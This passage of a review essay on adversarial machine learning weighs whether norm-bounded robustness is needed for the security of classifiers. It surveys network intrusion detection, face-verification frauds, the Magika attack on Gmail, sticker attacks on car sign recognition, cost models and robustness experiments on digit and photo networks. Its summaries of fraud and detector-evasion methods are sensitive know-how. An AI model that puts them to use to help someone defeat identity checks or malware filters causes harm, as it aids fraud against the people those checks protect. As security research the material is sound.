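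- Features depend on each other. For example, nobody can make a connection last longer while shortening the gaps between packets in both directions.
- Some features describe the victim's replies, which the attacker doesn't control.
- Careless edits can break the attack. The receiving computer discards a packet with a faulty header, and a changed payload may no longer do any harm.

elShehaby and Matrawy consider three approaches at least partly practical: making blind changes to packets, finding indirect signs of the system's verdict, and training a substitute model on similar data. Their experiments also indicate that regular retraining makes gradient-based attacks less effective, even if the retraining includes no adversarial examples.

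Because of these constraints, a norm ball describes the attacker poorly. The ball around a feature list contains combinations that no traffic could produce, such as a connection that is half TCP and half UDP. It also leaves out changes that an attacker can easily make, such as waiting ten times as long between packets. A model's only failures inside the ball could be on impossible inputs, and those failures would pose no danger. Such a case would support the critics' argument that norm robustness is not necessary for security.

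In May 2026 the same researchers published *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, which covers about 2,200 combinations of models and attacks. They found that a network with a single hidden layer and about 30 features resisted gradient-based attacks better than deeper, adversarially trained networks. At a budget of 0.5, attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time against the small network and more than half of the time against the deep ones. They conclude that defences against such attacks bring little benefit for the effort they take in this field, because the attacks are not very practical.

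The experiments don't support the claim about practicality, because they tested only gradient-based attacks by an attacker with full knowledge. For the claim that no real intruder is known to have used gradients, elShehaby and Matrawy cite Apruzzese and colleagues, so the 2026 paper adds no new incident data. There is also reason to doubt the small network's robustness, which elShehaby and Matrawy attribute partly to units that often give the attacker a gradient of exactly zero, an effect known as gradient masking. Masking can make an attack fail without making the model any more correct, and it wouldn't hinder real attackers if they guess instead of using gradients.

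### Faces and identity documents

MITRE ATLAS also lists frauds against systems that verify people's faces. In the United States, a man filed unemployment claims under stolen identities. He put photographs of himself in different wigs on fake driving licences, then wore the matching wig in the selfie that ID.me, an identity-checking service, compared with each licence. In China, two people got into a government tax system by animating high-resolution photographs of other people's faces and feeding the videos to a modified phone in place of its camera's picture.

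The licences and selfies were non-suspicious inputs, because they had to pass for a genuine applicant's. The videos come closer to an unconstrained input, since they only had to pass software checks. But neither fraud depended on making a face-matching model confuse two similar pictures. The man in the wig was the man on the licence, and the videos showed the faces that the tax system was checking for, so a face matcher with perfect norm robustness would have accepted both. The frauds succeeded because other checks failed to detect a forged document and the absence of a live person in front of the camera.

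### What the absence of subtle attacks can show

Phishing and identity fraud are real-world counterexamples to the claim that Lp-norm robustness is sufficient for security. It is much harder to tell whether attackers also use tiny optimised changes, because the only evidence that they don't is that nobody has found any.

How much this lack of evidence means depends on whether anybody would have noticed an optimised attack. If the 100 phishing pages were a random sample and the researchers could recognise every optimised one, finding none would show, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 3% of such pages were optimised. But optimised pages are hard to recognise, because an analyst can't notice a change that is too small to see, and in a company's logs the resulting error looks like any other mistake by the model. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe proving that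 nobody computes gradients as a *probatio diabolica*, a legal term for a proof that is impossible to provide. They call for forensic methods that could identify optimised inputs after the fact.

Public databases are an even weaker guide, since they depend on victims and journalists to report what happened, and companies have little reason to disclose how someone fooled their systems. Draganovic and colleagues received their phishing pages only after signing a confidentiality agreement, and they refer to the company by a made-up name. The phishing records are also limited evidence about people who try to defeat face recognition or content moderation, because those attackers have different goals and see different responses from the system.

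From the phishing evidence, it is fairly safe to conclude that crude tricks were the normal way to get past a detector in 2022. If optimised attacks had been common, they would probably have left some trace among the thousands of pages that analysts reviewed each month, because not every attempt would have succeeded completely. A company with a limited budget therefore had good reason to deal with crude tricks first.

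These attacks are much weaker evidence that attackers will go on ignoring subtle changes. Attackers had easy methods that worked, and a defender who blocks those methods gives them a reason to look for others. The alternatives are also becoming easier to build. Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued in a comment quoted by Apruzzese and colleagues that the main work in such an attack was engineering a tool that could produce many varied attacks without leaving an obvious signature, rather than running the optimisation. AI coding agents can now do much of that engineering, so the effort an attack required in 2022 is a poor guide to what it requires today.

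## Whether a system can be secure without norm robustness

Most classifiers work inside a larger system, which controls who can submit an input, what reaches the model, and what happens after the model produces an output. If the rest of the system reliably stops attackers, the system may be secure even though its model misclassifies some input in almost every norm ball. Critics have this possibility in mind when they say norm robustness isn't necessary for security.

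### Barriers outside the model

In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) report on attacking machine-learning systems with millions of users. Their attacks seldom worked on the first attempt, even though they had full access to the systems' code and models. They suggest that a system should stop passing inputs to the model and stop revealing its answers once someone has submitted several bad inputs. Gilmer and colleagues make a similar point about social media sites, which might ban a user at the first attempt to upload a prohibited picture. An attacker who has to query the model hundreds of times to learn about it would then need a steady supply of new accounts. A lockout does little, however, against an attacker who has a copy of the model and can test attacks on it privately.

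Attackers also differ in how directly they control the input. A customer of a cloud image service uploads a file and can set every pixel in it. Someone in front of a camera has to print, project or build something, and light, distance and angle then affect the pixels the camera records. Evtimov and colleagues found that physical adversarial objects fooled a model in some video frames but not others, and they suggest treating such unstable answers as a possible sign of attack. Extra sensors make attacks harder still. Apple's Face ID uses a depth map of the face as well as a picture, although Gilmer and colleagues cite a successful attack on it.

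Some barriers operate after the model has answered. A voice assistant can announce a command before carrying it out, and a website can let users flag pictures that its filter missed.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, measured how much a complete system can differ from a model on its own. They tested stickers from published attacks, meant to hide a sign from a detector, on four popular car models with stop signs and speed-limit signs. The original papers reported an average success rate of 51.6%. On the cars, the stickers had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations they tested and worked every time in the other two.

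Part of the explanation may be that the researchers had to prepare the stickers on other models, because they couldn't inspect the ones in the cars. But they also found that commercial systems commonly keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. A sticker therefore has to hide the sign at every check. If a car checks 20 times on its approach, and the sticker has an independent 90% chance of working each time, the sign has only about a 12% chance of staying hidden throughout. The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there. Over 20 checks, a fake sign with an independent 10% chance of being detected each time has about an 88% chance of being detected at least once.

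Systems can also introduce new weaknesses. Evtimov and colleagues often traced vulnerabilities to the code that combined several models' answers. In other cases, one model let through an invalid input that later models couldn't handle. Making each model norm robust probably wouldn't have fixed these flaws. The researchers also don't expect their own remedies to work indefinitely.

### Comparing the costs

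Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies should rely on barriers of this kind. They start with a simple comparison of costs. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, z the accuracy that a company gives up by switching to a robust one, and p the share of inputs that come from attackers. Assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, and that the robust model handles attacks as well as it handles everything else. If all errors cost the same, the two models break even when

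z = A · p

When ordinary accuracy is 95% and one input in a hundred is an attack, the robust model is worth having only if its accuracy is at least 94.05%.

Raff and colleagues acknowledge that errors don't all cost the same. A bank may recover a loan that it granted by mistake, but not one that a fraudster has moved abroad. If an attacker's success costs k times as much as an ordinary error, their equation gives

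z = k · p · A / (1 − p + k · p)

In the same example, the robust model can lose up to 8.7 points of accuracy if k is 10, and almost 48 points if k is 100, before the ordinary model becomes the better choice. The comparison therefore supports the ordinary model only where attacks are rare or do little extra harm. It also treats p as fixed, although attackers who discover an easy attack will probably try it more often. But it overstates the value of robust models, which in reality handle attacks much worse than ordinary inputs and cost more to train.

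Companies can lower p without touching the model. Raff and colleagues suggest requiring a credit card or cryptographic key for access, adding human-written rules, and retraining often enough that a prepared attack stops working. They also recommend checking a random sample of predictions by hand to get some idea of how large p is.

They then reviewed eight cases that other sources present as real-world attacks, most of them from MITRE ATLAS. Three concern copied or leaked data and models. The other five involve an input meant to fool a model:

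| Attack | Who did it | Remedy that Raff and colleagues propose |
|---|---|---|
| Strings from an antivirus product's list of trusted files, added to malware (Cylance) | Security researchers | A robust model |
| Spam prepared on a copy of the filter (Proofpoint) | Security researchers | None, since other layers still worked |
| Printed patch on a hat, to defeat face recognition | Academics | Cropping, a varying threshold or a person who looks at the picture |
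| Sound played during speech, to pass for another speaker | Academics | Accepting only registered devices |
| Animated photographs shown to a Chinese tax system | Criminals | Fingerprints, or keys issued in person |

The remedies are plausible, but Raff and colleagues didn't test them, and the evidence that Proofpoint's other layers still worked comes from the company's own advisory. Cylance is the clearest exception to the researchers' advice. It sold its product to home users, so anyone could reverse-engineer it, and Raff and colleagues see few workable remedies other than a more robust model. Even for Cylance, robustness within a small norm ball wouldn't have been enough, because an attacker could add as many trusted strings as the file would hold.

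They also recommend robust methods, though only as a second line of defence, for a face-recognition company that had left its code and training data open to the internet. Their title is stronger than their findings, which support using robust models where attackers can obtain the model.

### The set-inclusion reply

The best argument for necessity starts from the critics' own claim that real attackers have more freedom than the standard rules allow. Suppose someone may change a picture in any way that leaves its content intact. A change too small to notice leaves the content intact, so that person may make it too. Write x for the original picture, B for the norm ball around it, A for the attacker's action space, and E for the inputs that the model gets wrong. The argument then runs:

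1. The model isn't norm robust at x, so B contains at least one input from E.
2. The attacker can submit every input in B, so B is a subset of A.
3. Therefore A also contains an input from E, and the attacker can use it.

Giving the attacker more options enlarges A but can't remove a bad input already in it, so a model that withstands every content-preserving change must also withstand the tiny ones. The heavily cropped boxing match shows that norm robustness isn't sufficient, but it is no evidence that norm robustness is unnecessary.

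Gilmer and colleagues accept both ideas behind this argument: indistinguishable changes are content-preserving by definition, and a more powerful attacker can always mimic a weaker one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) concludes that a lack of Lp robustness "almost certainly" implies a lack of robustness to more realistic attackers, though it agrees that having the first doesn't imply having the second. Goodfellow is an author of both papers, so the two positions may be closer than they look. Mangal and colleagues go further, calling resistance to norm-bounded attacks a minimal requirement wherever security is critical.

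The three steps are valid. To get from them to the security of a real system, one has to assume that:

- the action space contains the ball, or at least a bad input inside it;
- the attacker can find such an input;
- security means that the model alone never makes an error an attacker could cause.

The action space usually contains the ball when the attacker can edit a digital file freely. It may not contain the ball when the attacker has to work through a camera, or when most of the ball consists of impossible inputs, like the network connection that is half TCP and half UDP. The ball also has to surround an input that is useful to the attacker. Someone who wants to post a particular picture gains nothing if the model fails only near a different one.

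Bad inputs can exist without anybody being able to find them. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) compares this to encryption. Someone with unlimited computing power could break any cipher that protects long messages with a short key, but such ciphers are safe in practice because nobody has that much power. A model might be safe in the same way if finding its errors took too much computation. But the paper cites a proof that when an input's features vary independently, an attacker can efficiently find errors by changing only a small share of those features. Anyone who has the weights of an ordinary image network can also usually find errors quickly with PGD.

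Defenders more often make the search difficult by hiding the model. Carlini and colleagues warn against relying on this, citing Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should remain secure even if attackers know how it works. A defender may keep a small secret, such as a key, if it is easy to replace and attackers can't work it out by querying the system. A complete model is a poor secret by this standard, because replacing it means training another one.

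The assumption about what security means is the most doubtful, because security engineers seldom aim for an unbreakable system. Evtimov and colleagues appeal to the principle of work factor, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975. Under this principle, a defence succeeds if an attack takes more money or effort than it is worth. A model's wrong answer may also do no harm if a person or another sensor corrects it in time.

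Mangal and colleagues themselves say that how a robust model affects the surrounding system is relatively unexplored. They cite research on camera-guided machines in which more accurate models led to stronger safety proofs. In some of this work, models trained for robustness also tended to be more accurate on the inputs where they were robust. These results suggest that robustness can help a system, but not that every system needs it.

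### An upload filter with a leaked model

Consider a social media site whose filter checks each picture for prohibited content and immediately publishes whatever passes. Someone leaks the model. A user who wants to post a particular intimate picture of a former partner uses PGD to alter the picture until the leaked copy accepts it, then uploads the result.

All three assumptions hold here. The user controls every pixel, and a picture that differs by a few steps of brightness still shows the same person. Having the weights makes the search easy, and the site can't detect it because it runs on the user's own computer. An account ban comes too late, because the first picture the user uploads already works. The site publishes it without further checks, so fooling the model is enough. If the model isn't norm robust around that picture, the site isn't secure against this user. A norm-robust model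 would block the faint change but might still let through a picture with a garish border.

Ad-blockers that recognise advertisements by their appearance are a close real-world match for the small-perturbation threat model. *AdVersarial* (2018) presents them as a direct answer to Gilmer and colleagues, and calls that threat model "entirely appropriate" for them. People who want an advertisement to get through have white-box access to the blocker's model and can prepare altered images in advance.

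In another example, Gmail used a model called Magika to identify the type of each attachment and send it to the right malware scanner. Google had published the model with its weights. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that fooled Magika 90% of the time. The changes were small in the L0 norm, at most 13 bytes per file, and didn't affect how the files worked.

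But getting malware through Gmail took more than fooling Magika. The researchers, who had Google's permission, also removed the file's extension, because Gmail appeared to use it to choose a scanner. They had to start from a malicious PDF that popular antivirus programs didn't detect. A recipient might have trouble opening a file without an extension, although it opened normally on one version of Linux.

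Google repaired the model without making it norm robust. Nasr and colleagues scrambled the input with one round of a standard encryption method, using a secret key, before the model processed it. An attacker with large resources who changed 50 bytes then succeeded only 20% of the time. Only retraining the model and keeping the new weights private would have left it vulnerable, since attacks prepared on one such model still fooled another 35% of the time with ten changed bytes, and attackers could do better by training several models.

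Someone with the key and the new weights could still defeat the repaired model, and changing the key would require retraining the model. Nasr and colleagues aimed only to ensure that the model was no longer the easiest part of the system to attack. Gmail still became harder to attack, which is evidence that a system can become more secure even if its model still misclassifies many points in the Lp ball.

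### A checkpoint with a guard

The assumptions fail in the critics' example of a guarded checkpoint, where a guard compares each visitor with the photograph that the model has matched to them. Even if the model has errors in the norm ball around every photograph the camera could take, an intruder has little chance of exploiting them.

Make-up can't brighten one pixel by two steps and darken the next, and the pattern would shift with every movement of the head. The intruder also has no copy of the model and can't practise at the entrance, because a failed attempt attracts the guard's attention. Even if a pattern fooled the model, the guard would see someone else's face on the screen. If one attempt in five fooled the camera, and the guard independently overlooked one mismatch in ten, only one attempt in fifty would succeed. The critics' prosthetic disguise could still work, but norm robustness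 offers no protection against such a large change.

The example depends on the guard actually comparing the faces. After a year of correct matches, a guard might stop checking. An intruder who could tamper with the connection between the camera and the computer would also regain control of the pixels, much as the tax fraudsters in China did with a modified phone.

### Where norm robustness is required

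Carlini and colleagues are right that if an attacker can submit any input in the norm ball, a model has to be norm robust to be correct in the worst case. Evidence that most attackers use cruder methods doesn't change that. But a system can be secure without a norm-robust model, as the critics argue, because it can block an attack before it reaches the model or correct the error afterwards. Mangal and colleagues' minimal requirement therefore applies to a security-critical system only when nothing else in it would stop the attack.

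It is hard to say how many systems resemble the upload filter. The survey by Grosse and colleagues suggests that few systems expose their models directly, although many are built on third-party models that attackers might be able to download. A strict requirement would be difficult to meet in any case, since according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), no defence yet satisfactorily combines provable guarantees, practical robustness and scalability to large models. For now, most people who run such models have to depend partly on other barriers.

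They could also lose those barriers by trusting norm robustness too much. Cullen and colleagues warn that a company with a certified model may see no need for other security measures. They add that an attacker who can read the certificates learns where not to look for errors and can search the remaining space more efficiently.

Raff and colleagues expect that as a company closes its ordinary security gaps, fooling the model will eventually become the easiest way to attack it. They advise governments, banks and suppliers of widely used models to assess their models and make the riskiest ones robust now, and other companies to include robustness in their long-term plans.

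## How norm-robust image classifiers fail under other changes

The barriers around a model matter less if norm robustness also protects it against changes outside the norm ball. It might, because a network that ignores faint noise may rely more on the shapes people use to recognise things, and so cope better with a picture that someone has tilted or scribbled on. From 2017, researchers tested this on networks trained against L∞ attacks, starting with the handwritten-digit network of Mądry and colleagues, which was then the strongest defence available for such images.

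### What fits inside a norm ball

An MNIST digit has 28 by 28 pixels, stored as 784 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). An L∞ budget of 0.3 allows an attacker to change every pixel by 0.3, which is a change with an L2 length of √(784 × 0.3²), or 8.4. The same budget doesn't allow the attacker to turn even one black pixel white, although that change has an L2 length of only 1.

| Change to a digit | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
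|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel changes by 0.3 | 784 | 235.2 | 8.4 | 0.3 |
| One pixel turns from black to white | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A vertical stroke 20 pixels tall moves one pixel sideways | 40 | 40 | 6.3 | 1 |

Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting an image by one pixel is, for most images, a large change in any Lp norm. When a white stroke 20 pixels tall on a black background moves one pixel to the right, 20 pixels along its right edge turn white and 20 along its left edge turn black, whatever the stroke's thickness. A person would hardly notice the move, but 40 pixels have changed by the largest possible amount. In a photograph, a shift barely alters a clear sky, but some pixels change greatly wherever a dark object meets a light one.

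Enlarging the L∞ ball wouldn't solve the problem, because including the shifted stroke would require a budget of 1, and a ball of that size contains every possible image.

The L∞ ball of radius 0.3 around a 784-pixel image of a digit is a cube in 784 dimensions. Its faces are 0.3 from the centre, but its corners are 8.4 away. An L2 ball around the same digit fits inside the cube only if its radius is at most 0.3, and it encloses the cube only if its radius is at least 8.4. At any radius in between, each ball contains changes that the other does not. Robustness throughout the cube therefore does not guarantee robustness throughout an L2 ball of radius greater than 0.3.

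Attacks exploit the regions where one Lp ball extends beyond another. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial lp-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, attacked ordinary networks on four image collections, once within an L1 ball and once within an L∞ ball. No successful change from either attack fell within the other attack's ball, even though most of the L1 ball's volume lies inside the L∞ ball. A random change from the L1 ball is spread thinly over many pixels, whereas an L1 attack concentrates the change on the few pixels where it does the most damage.

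### Attacks on an L∞-trained digit classifier

Mądry's group had invited other researchers to attack its MNIST network, on the condition that no pixel changed by more than 0.3. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, dropped this condition. They used the elastic-net attack, which looks for the change δ that minimises

c · f(x + δ) + β‖δ‖1 + ‖δ‖2²

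The term f is large while the network is still far from making the mistake the attacker wants, and the constants c and β set the balance between the terms. The L1 term favors changing a few pixels a lot and leaving most unchanged.

Sharma and Chen attacked the defended network without access to it, using digits they had altered on three undefended networks of the same design. At a medium attack setting, the defended network misread 94.5% of these digits. The changes had an average L2 length of 4.19, half the maximum the cube allows, but an average L∞ size of 0.97. PGD needed an L∞ budget of 0.8 to reach a similar success rate (99.9%), and its changes were about three times as long in L2.

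Sharma and Chen describe their altered digits as having minimal visual distortion, but they support this with sample pictures, not a test on people. The samples for this comparison come from a gentler setting, at which the defended network misread only 39.9% of the digits.

Gilmer and colleagues set no limit on the size of the change and required only that the digit stay readable. They treated every pixel more than two steps from a bright stroke as background and let an attack set those pixels to any value. The accuracy of Mądry's network fell to 0%. In another test, they drew a line across the digit at a random position and angle. This attack required no knowledge of the network, and the median number of tries before an error was six.

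Without the same figures for an undefended network, we can't tell from these two tests whether L∞ training helped a little, did nothing or made matters worse. A stray line can make a 1 look like a 4 or a 7, so people might make a few of the same errors, but nobody would misread a digit because of clutter in a distant corner.

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) examines the first layer of a digit classifier to explain how it resists L∞ attacks. Many of the layer's units output zero until a pixel's brightness exceeds the attack budget of 0.3. Most pixels in a digit image are black, so an attacker who can brighten each pixel by at most 0.3 never activates these units, but an attacker who turns one pixel fully white does. The network has learned to roughly round each pixel to black or white, which protects it well against faint noise but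 not against a few bright dots.

In their tests, L∞ training brought almost no benefit outside the L∞ norm. Their L∞-trained network classified 91.1% of digits correctly under L∞ attack, but only 12.1% under an L1 budget of 10 and 11.3% under an L2 budget of 2. An ordinary network scored 12.4% and 8.5% under the same L1 and L2 budgets.

Sharma and Chen also tried training with larger L∞ budgets. At 0.3, the network scored 91% under attack. At 0.4, it scored 11.35% on both altered and unaltered digits, which is what a network would get by answering "1" every time. No method could succeed at 0.5 or above, because the attacker can turn every digit into the same uniform grey. Rounding each pixel should still work for most digits at 0.4, so the failure there probably comes from the training method.

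### Rotations and shifts

Small rotations and shifts are a fairer test of everyday usefulness, because cameras rarely line up perfectly with what they photograph. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction. Because these changes have only three settings (an angle and two distances), the researchers could try 775 combinations on each image and count it as misread if any of them caused an error.

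The table gives the percentage of images that each network classified correctly:

| Network | Unaltered | One random change | Worst shift | Worst rotation | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.31 | 94.23 | 89.80 | 70.98 | 26.02 |
| MNIST, L∞-trained | 98.65 | 88.02 | 34.13 | 72.03 | 1.20 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.62 | 60.93 | 66.17 | 24.71 | 2.80 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞-trained | 80.21 | 58.33 | 59.02 | 20.98 | 6.02 |

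On digits, L∞ training seems to have made the network less robust, almost entirely by making it more sensitive to shifts. The two networks handled rotations about equally well. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the L∞-trained network did slightly worse under shifts or rotations alone and slightly better under the worst combination of the two, where both networks failed on more than nine images in ten.

L∞ training may not always harm digit networks. In a similar test by Tramèr and Boneh, an ordinary digit network scored 0.0% and an L∞-trained one scored 0.2%. In both experiments, L∞ training gave next to no protection against rotations and shifts, but only the earlier one suggests that it makes a network worse.

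An attacker needs very little skill to exploit this weakness. Engstrom and colleagues tried ten random combinations of rotation and translation per image, using no knowledge of the network, and reduced accuracy to 51% for the L∞-trained digit network and 19% for the CIFAR-10 one. An attack that followed the gradient of the loss was weaker, leaving the same networks at 81% and 33%. The loss rises and falls many times as the image turns, so the attack gets stuck on small peaks.

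### Certificates in another norm

All these figures come from networks that resisted L∞ attacks but had no proof of robustness. A certificate for L∞ changes of up to 0.1 automatically covers L2 changes only up to 0.1. To test whether certified networks are robust beyond this guarantee, Croce and Hein took networks trained for provable L∞ robustness, attacked them, and tried to certify them in other norms. The proofs and attacks together give a range for the true robust error.

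The figures below are the robust error, in per cent, of networks trained with one well-known method. The L2 budgets were 0.3 for digits and clothing, 0.2 for traffic signs and 0.1 for CIFAR-10.

| Image collection | Under L∞ changes | Under L2 changes | Under L1 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 4.4 | 2.8 to 100 | 3.6 to 100 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 32.4 | 30.5 to 99.2 | 42.7 to 100 |
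| German traffic signs | 36.1 to 36.6 | 41.1 to 77.7 | 87.8 to 100 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 46.6 to 48.0 | 39.9 to 66.1 | 51.9 to 100 |

The networks had no useful L2 guarantee for digits and clothing, and a partial one for traffic signs and CIFAR-10. A different training method lowered the upper limit for traffic signs to 41.7%. In L1, almost no image in any of the four collections had a guarantee.

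The certified digit network probably resists most L2 changes within the budget, even though the proof method couldn't confirm this. The attacks fooled it on only 2.8% of images within that budget. This makes sense, because every successful L2 change that Croce and Hein found on an ordinary digit network was also within the L∞ budget.

On traffic signs, L1 attacks fooled the L∞-certified network 87.8% of the time, compared with 60.5% for an ordinary network. The certified network also misclassified more unaltered signs (15.6% against 6.8%), but this explains less than nine of the 27 percentage points between them.

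### Whether these attacks break the rules

Defenders of norm-based research can object that these attacks are irrelevant to what the networks were built for. Mądry and colleagues offered a network that resists L∞ changes of up to 0.3. On this view, changing a pixel by 0.97 or rotating the digit doesn't refute their claim, because the claim doesn't cover such changes.

This is a good defence of the researchers' claim, and Gilmer and colleagues accept it. They say their 0% result was unsurprising because the network was designed only for the L∞ budget. Mądry also co-authored the study on rotations, so people who built the L∞ defence helped to document its limits.

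But the objection doesn't show that the network is secure. That conclusion requires either a reason why attackers must stay inside the L∞ ball or evidence that the network's robustness extends beyond it. The earlier examples of pirates, phishers and spammers cast doubt on the first, and the experiments on digits and photographs cast doubt on the second.

According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow and his co-authors had hoped that a solution to their toy problem would carry over to other problems. Instead, the best defences came from training networks directly to score well on the toy problem. This training doesn't push a network to learn anything that the score doesn't reward, as the brightness thresholds in the digit network show.

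### Training on several kinds of change

Adding the missing changes to the training works well for a single kind of change. Engstrom and colleagues tried ten random combinations of rotation and shift on each training image and trained the network on the one it handled worst. Accuracy under the worst combination rose from 26% to 97% on digits and from 3% to 69% on CIFAR-10. But in Tramèr and Boneh's experiments, networks trained only on rotations and shifts scored 0.0% under L∞ attack on both datasets.

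Combining a network that resists noise with one that resists rotation is of limited help, because an attacker can still fool either one with the change it can't handle. The networks then disagree, and the system needs a way to choose between their answers.

Tramèr and Boneh therefore asked whether a single classifier could resist several kinds of change at once. They began with artificial data for which they could prove the answer. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two kinds of features:

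- One strong feature, x0, which equals y with probability p0 and −y otherwise.
- Many weak features, x1 to xd, each of which is yη plus random noise with a spread of 1, where η = α/√d.

Suppose that p0 is 0.95, d is 10,000 and α is 2, so that η is 0.02. A single weak feature barely predicts the label, because its noise is 50 times as large as its signal. But the sum of all 10,000 averages +200 or −200, depending on the label, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label about 97.7% of the time.

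A classifier that uses only x0 is right 95% of the time, and no L∞ change smaller than 1 can alter its prediction. But an L1 budget of 2 is enough to turn x0 from +1 into −1. A classifier that uses only the sum resists that L1 budget, which can move a total of about 200 by just 2. But an L∞ budget of 0.04, which is 2η, lets an attacker move every weak feature by that amount in the wrong direction, changing the average total from 200 to −200.

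One might hope that a cleverer classifier could combine the two clues and resist both attackers. A short argument shows that none can:

1. Take examples with label +1 and let the L∞ attacker subtract 2η from every weak feature. The strong feature is still +1 with probability p0, but the weak features now average −η.
2. Take examples with label −1 and let the L1 attacker reverse the sign of x0. The strong feature was −1 with probability p0, so now it is +1 with probability p0. The weak features average −η, as they always did for this label.
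3. The two attackers have produced inputs with exactly the same distribution, but the correct answers are opposite. Whatever a classifier answers to such an input, it is wrong for one of the two groups, so its error rates on the groups add up to 1.
4. The same holds with the labels swapped. Averaged over both labels, the error under L∞ attack and the error under L1 attack must therefore add up to at least 1.

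The average of the two error rates is thus at least one half. A classifier that ignores its input and always answers +1 achieves this minimum. An attacker who can choose between the two kinds of change for each input makes any classifier wrong at least half the time, regardless of its size or training.

Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar result for L∞ changes combined with rotations and shifts. A small rotation or shift can move x0 in among the weak features, so a classifier has to ignore every position where x0 might be. It then depends on features that L∞ noise can reverse. The lower bound on the average error approaches one half as the number of these positions grows.

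It is unclear how far this result applies to photographs. Tramèr and Boneh caution that their data are much simpler than real images and do not necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable. The proof also depends on how large a change each norm allows, and they describe other settings in which a classifier can resist both L∞ and L1 changes. People can read digits that are slightly tilted or slightly noisy, so real images must contain features that survive both. Still, the proof shows that robustness in one norm can require a classifier to rely on features that are fragile in another.

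### Measured losses

Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on several kinds of change together to find out how serious the conflict is for real images. For each training image, they ran one attack of each kind and trained either on all the results or on only the most damaging one. Training on only the most damaging result gave slightly better protection against an attacker who can pick any of the changes.

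The table shows percentage accuracy against such an attacker. The "ceiling" is the lowest score among separate networks, each trained and tested on just one kind of change. A single network could reach it if there were no conflict. The last column shows accuracy against an attacker who mixes two kinds of change within one image.

| Images and changes | L∞ training only | Training on all the changes | Ceiling | Mixed attack on the jointly trained network |
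|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: L∞, L1 and L2 | 6.8 | 52.4 | 71.8 | Not tested |
| MNIST: L∞, rotations and shifts | 0.2 | 83.8 | 91.4 | 62.6 |
| CIFAR-10: L∞ and L1 | 16.4 | 61.1 | 66.2 | 58.0 |
| CIFAR-10: L∞, rotations and shifts | 8.7 | 65.7 | 71.0 | 56.0 |

Joint training is far better than L∞ training alone, and in three of the four cases it comes within eight points of the ceiling. The trade-off therefore exists in real images but is much milder than in the artificial data. However, the L∞ budget for CIFAR-10 was only 4/255, half the usual one, and no CIFAR-10 network had to handle more than two kinds of change.

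The large loss on MNIST occurred because the jointly trained network also learned brightness thresholds, which masked its gradients. As a result, the L1 and L2 attacks used in training seldom found the network's errors, and it never learned to correct them. Attacks that didn't need gradients later found those errors.

The CIFAR-10 networks had a different weakness, reaching 100% accuracy on their training images but doing much worse on new ones. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks memorised images because they couldn't learn features that survive both kinds of change. If so, more training data might narrow the gap, although the experiment didn't test this.

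*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), which presents another method of joint training, suggests that these accuracies may be too high because the attacks didn't start from several random points. But Tramèr and Boneh report 40 restarts on MNIST and 20 on CIFAR-10 for their main gradient-based attacks, so this is unlikely to make much difference.

The mixed attacks are a bigger problem for the remedy. An attacker might use half the permitted rotation together with half the permitted L∞ noise. Each part is weaker than a change the network trained on, but accuracy on MNIST fell by another 21 points. Mixing L∞ and L1 changes did much less damage. If a classifier adds up weighted pixels, half of one change plus half of another moves the total by the average of their full effects, which can't exceed the larger one. Networks behave roughly like this close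 to an ordinary image. A rotation moves pixels instead of adding to their values, so this reasoning doesn't apply.

Joint training also takes more compute with each change added to the list, because every training step has to run another attack. The defender has to finish the list before the attacker chooses a change. An attacker who can stick a patch on an object or scribble on the background can make changes that none of these networks trained on.

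Certificates can cover several norms too. If a network is certified on an image of a digit against L1 changes of up to 1 and L∞ changes of up to 0.1, those two certificates alone guarantee safety against L2 changes of up to about 0.105. Croce and Hein noticed that this L2 guarantee rises to 0.316 where the network's output is linear. The border between two answers is flat there, and a flat border that does not cross either certified region cannot cross a straight line joining them.

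They trained networks to have wide regions of this kind around each image. Under an attacker who could choose any of the three norms, the proven upper limit on robust error was 20.8% for digits, between 52% and 53% for clothing and traffic signs, and 64.6% for CIFAR-10. For almost all the other networks they tested, the limit was at or close to 100%. But the perturbation budgets were very small (2/255 in L∞ for CIFAR-10), and the CIFAR-10 network misclassified 47% of unaltered images.

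### How newer networks compare

Defences have improved a great deal since 2019, so weak training might explain the early failures. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) provide a way to check this in *Adversarial Frontiers*. They attacked 30 published defences in four norms, including norms the defences had not been trained on. For each image, they combined several attacks to find the smallest change that caused an error.

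Twelve of their 20 CIFAR-10 networks had trained on L∞ changes alone. One of these failed on every image in every norm, including its own. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the other eleven and for five networks with different training:

| Training | L1 budget of 12 | L2 budget of 0.5 | L∞ budget of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ (range of eleven networks) | 4 to 15 | 58 to 70 | 51 to 68 |
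| L2 (Rade's network) | 43.6 | 77.1 | 44.0 |
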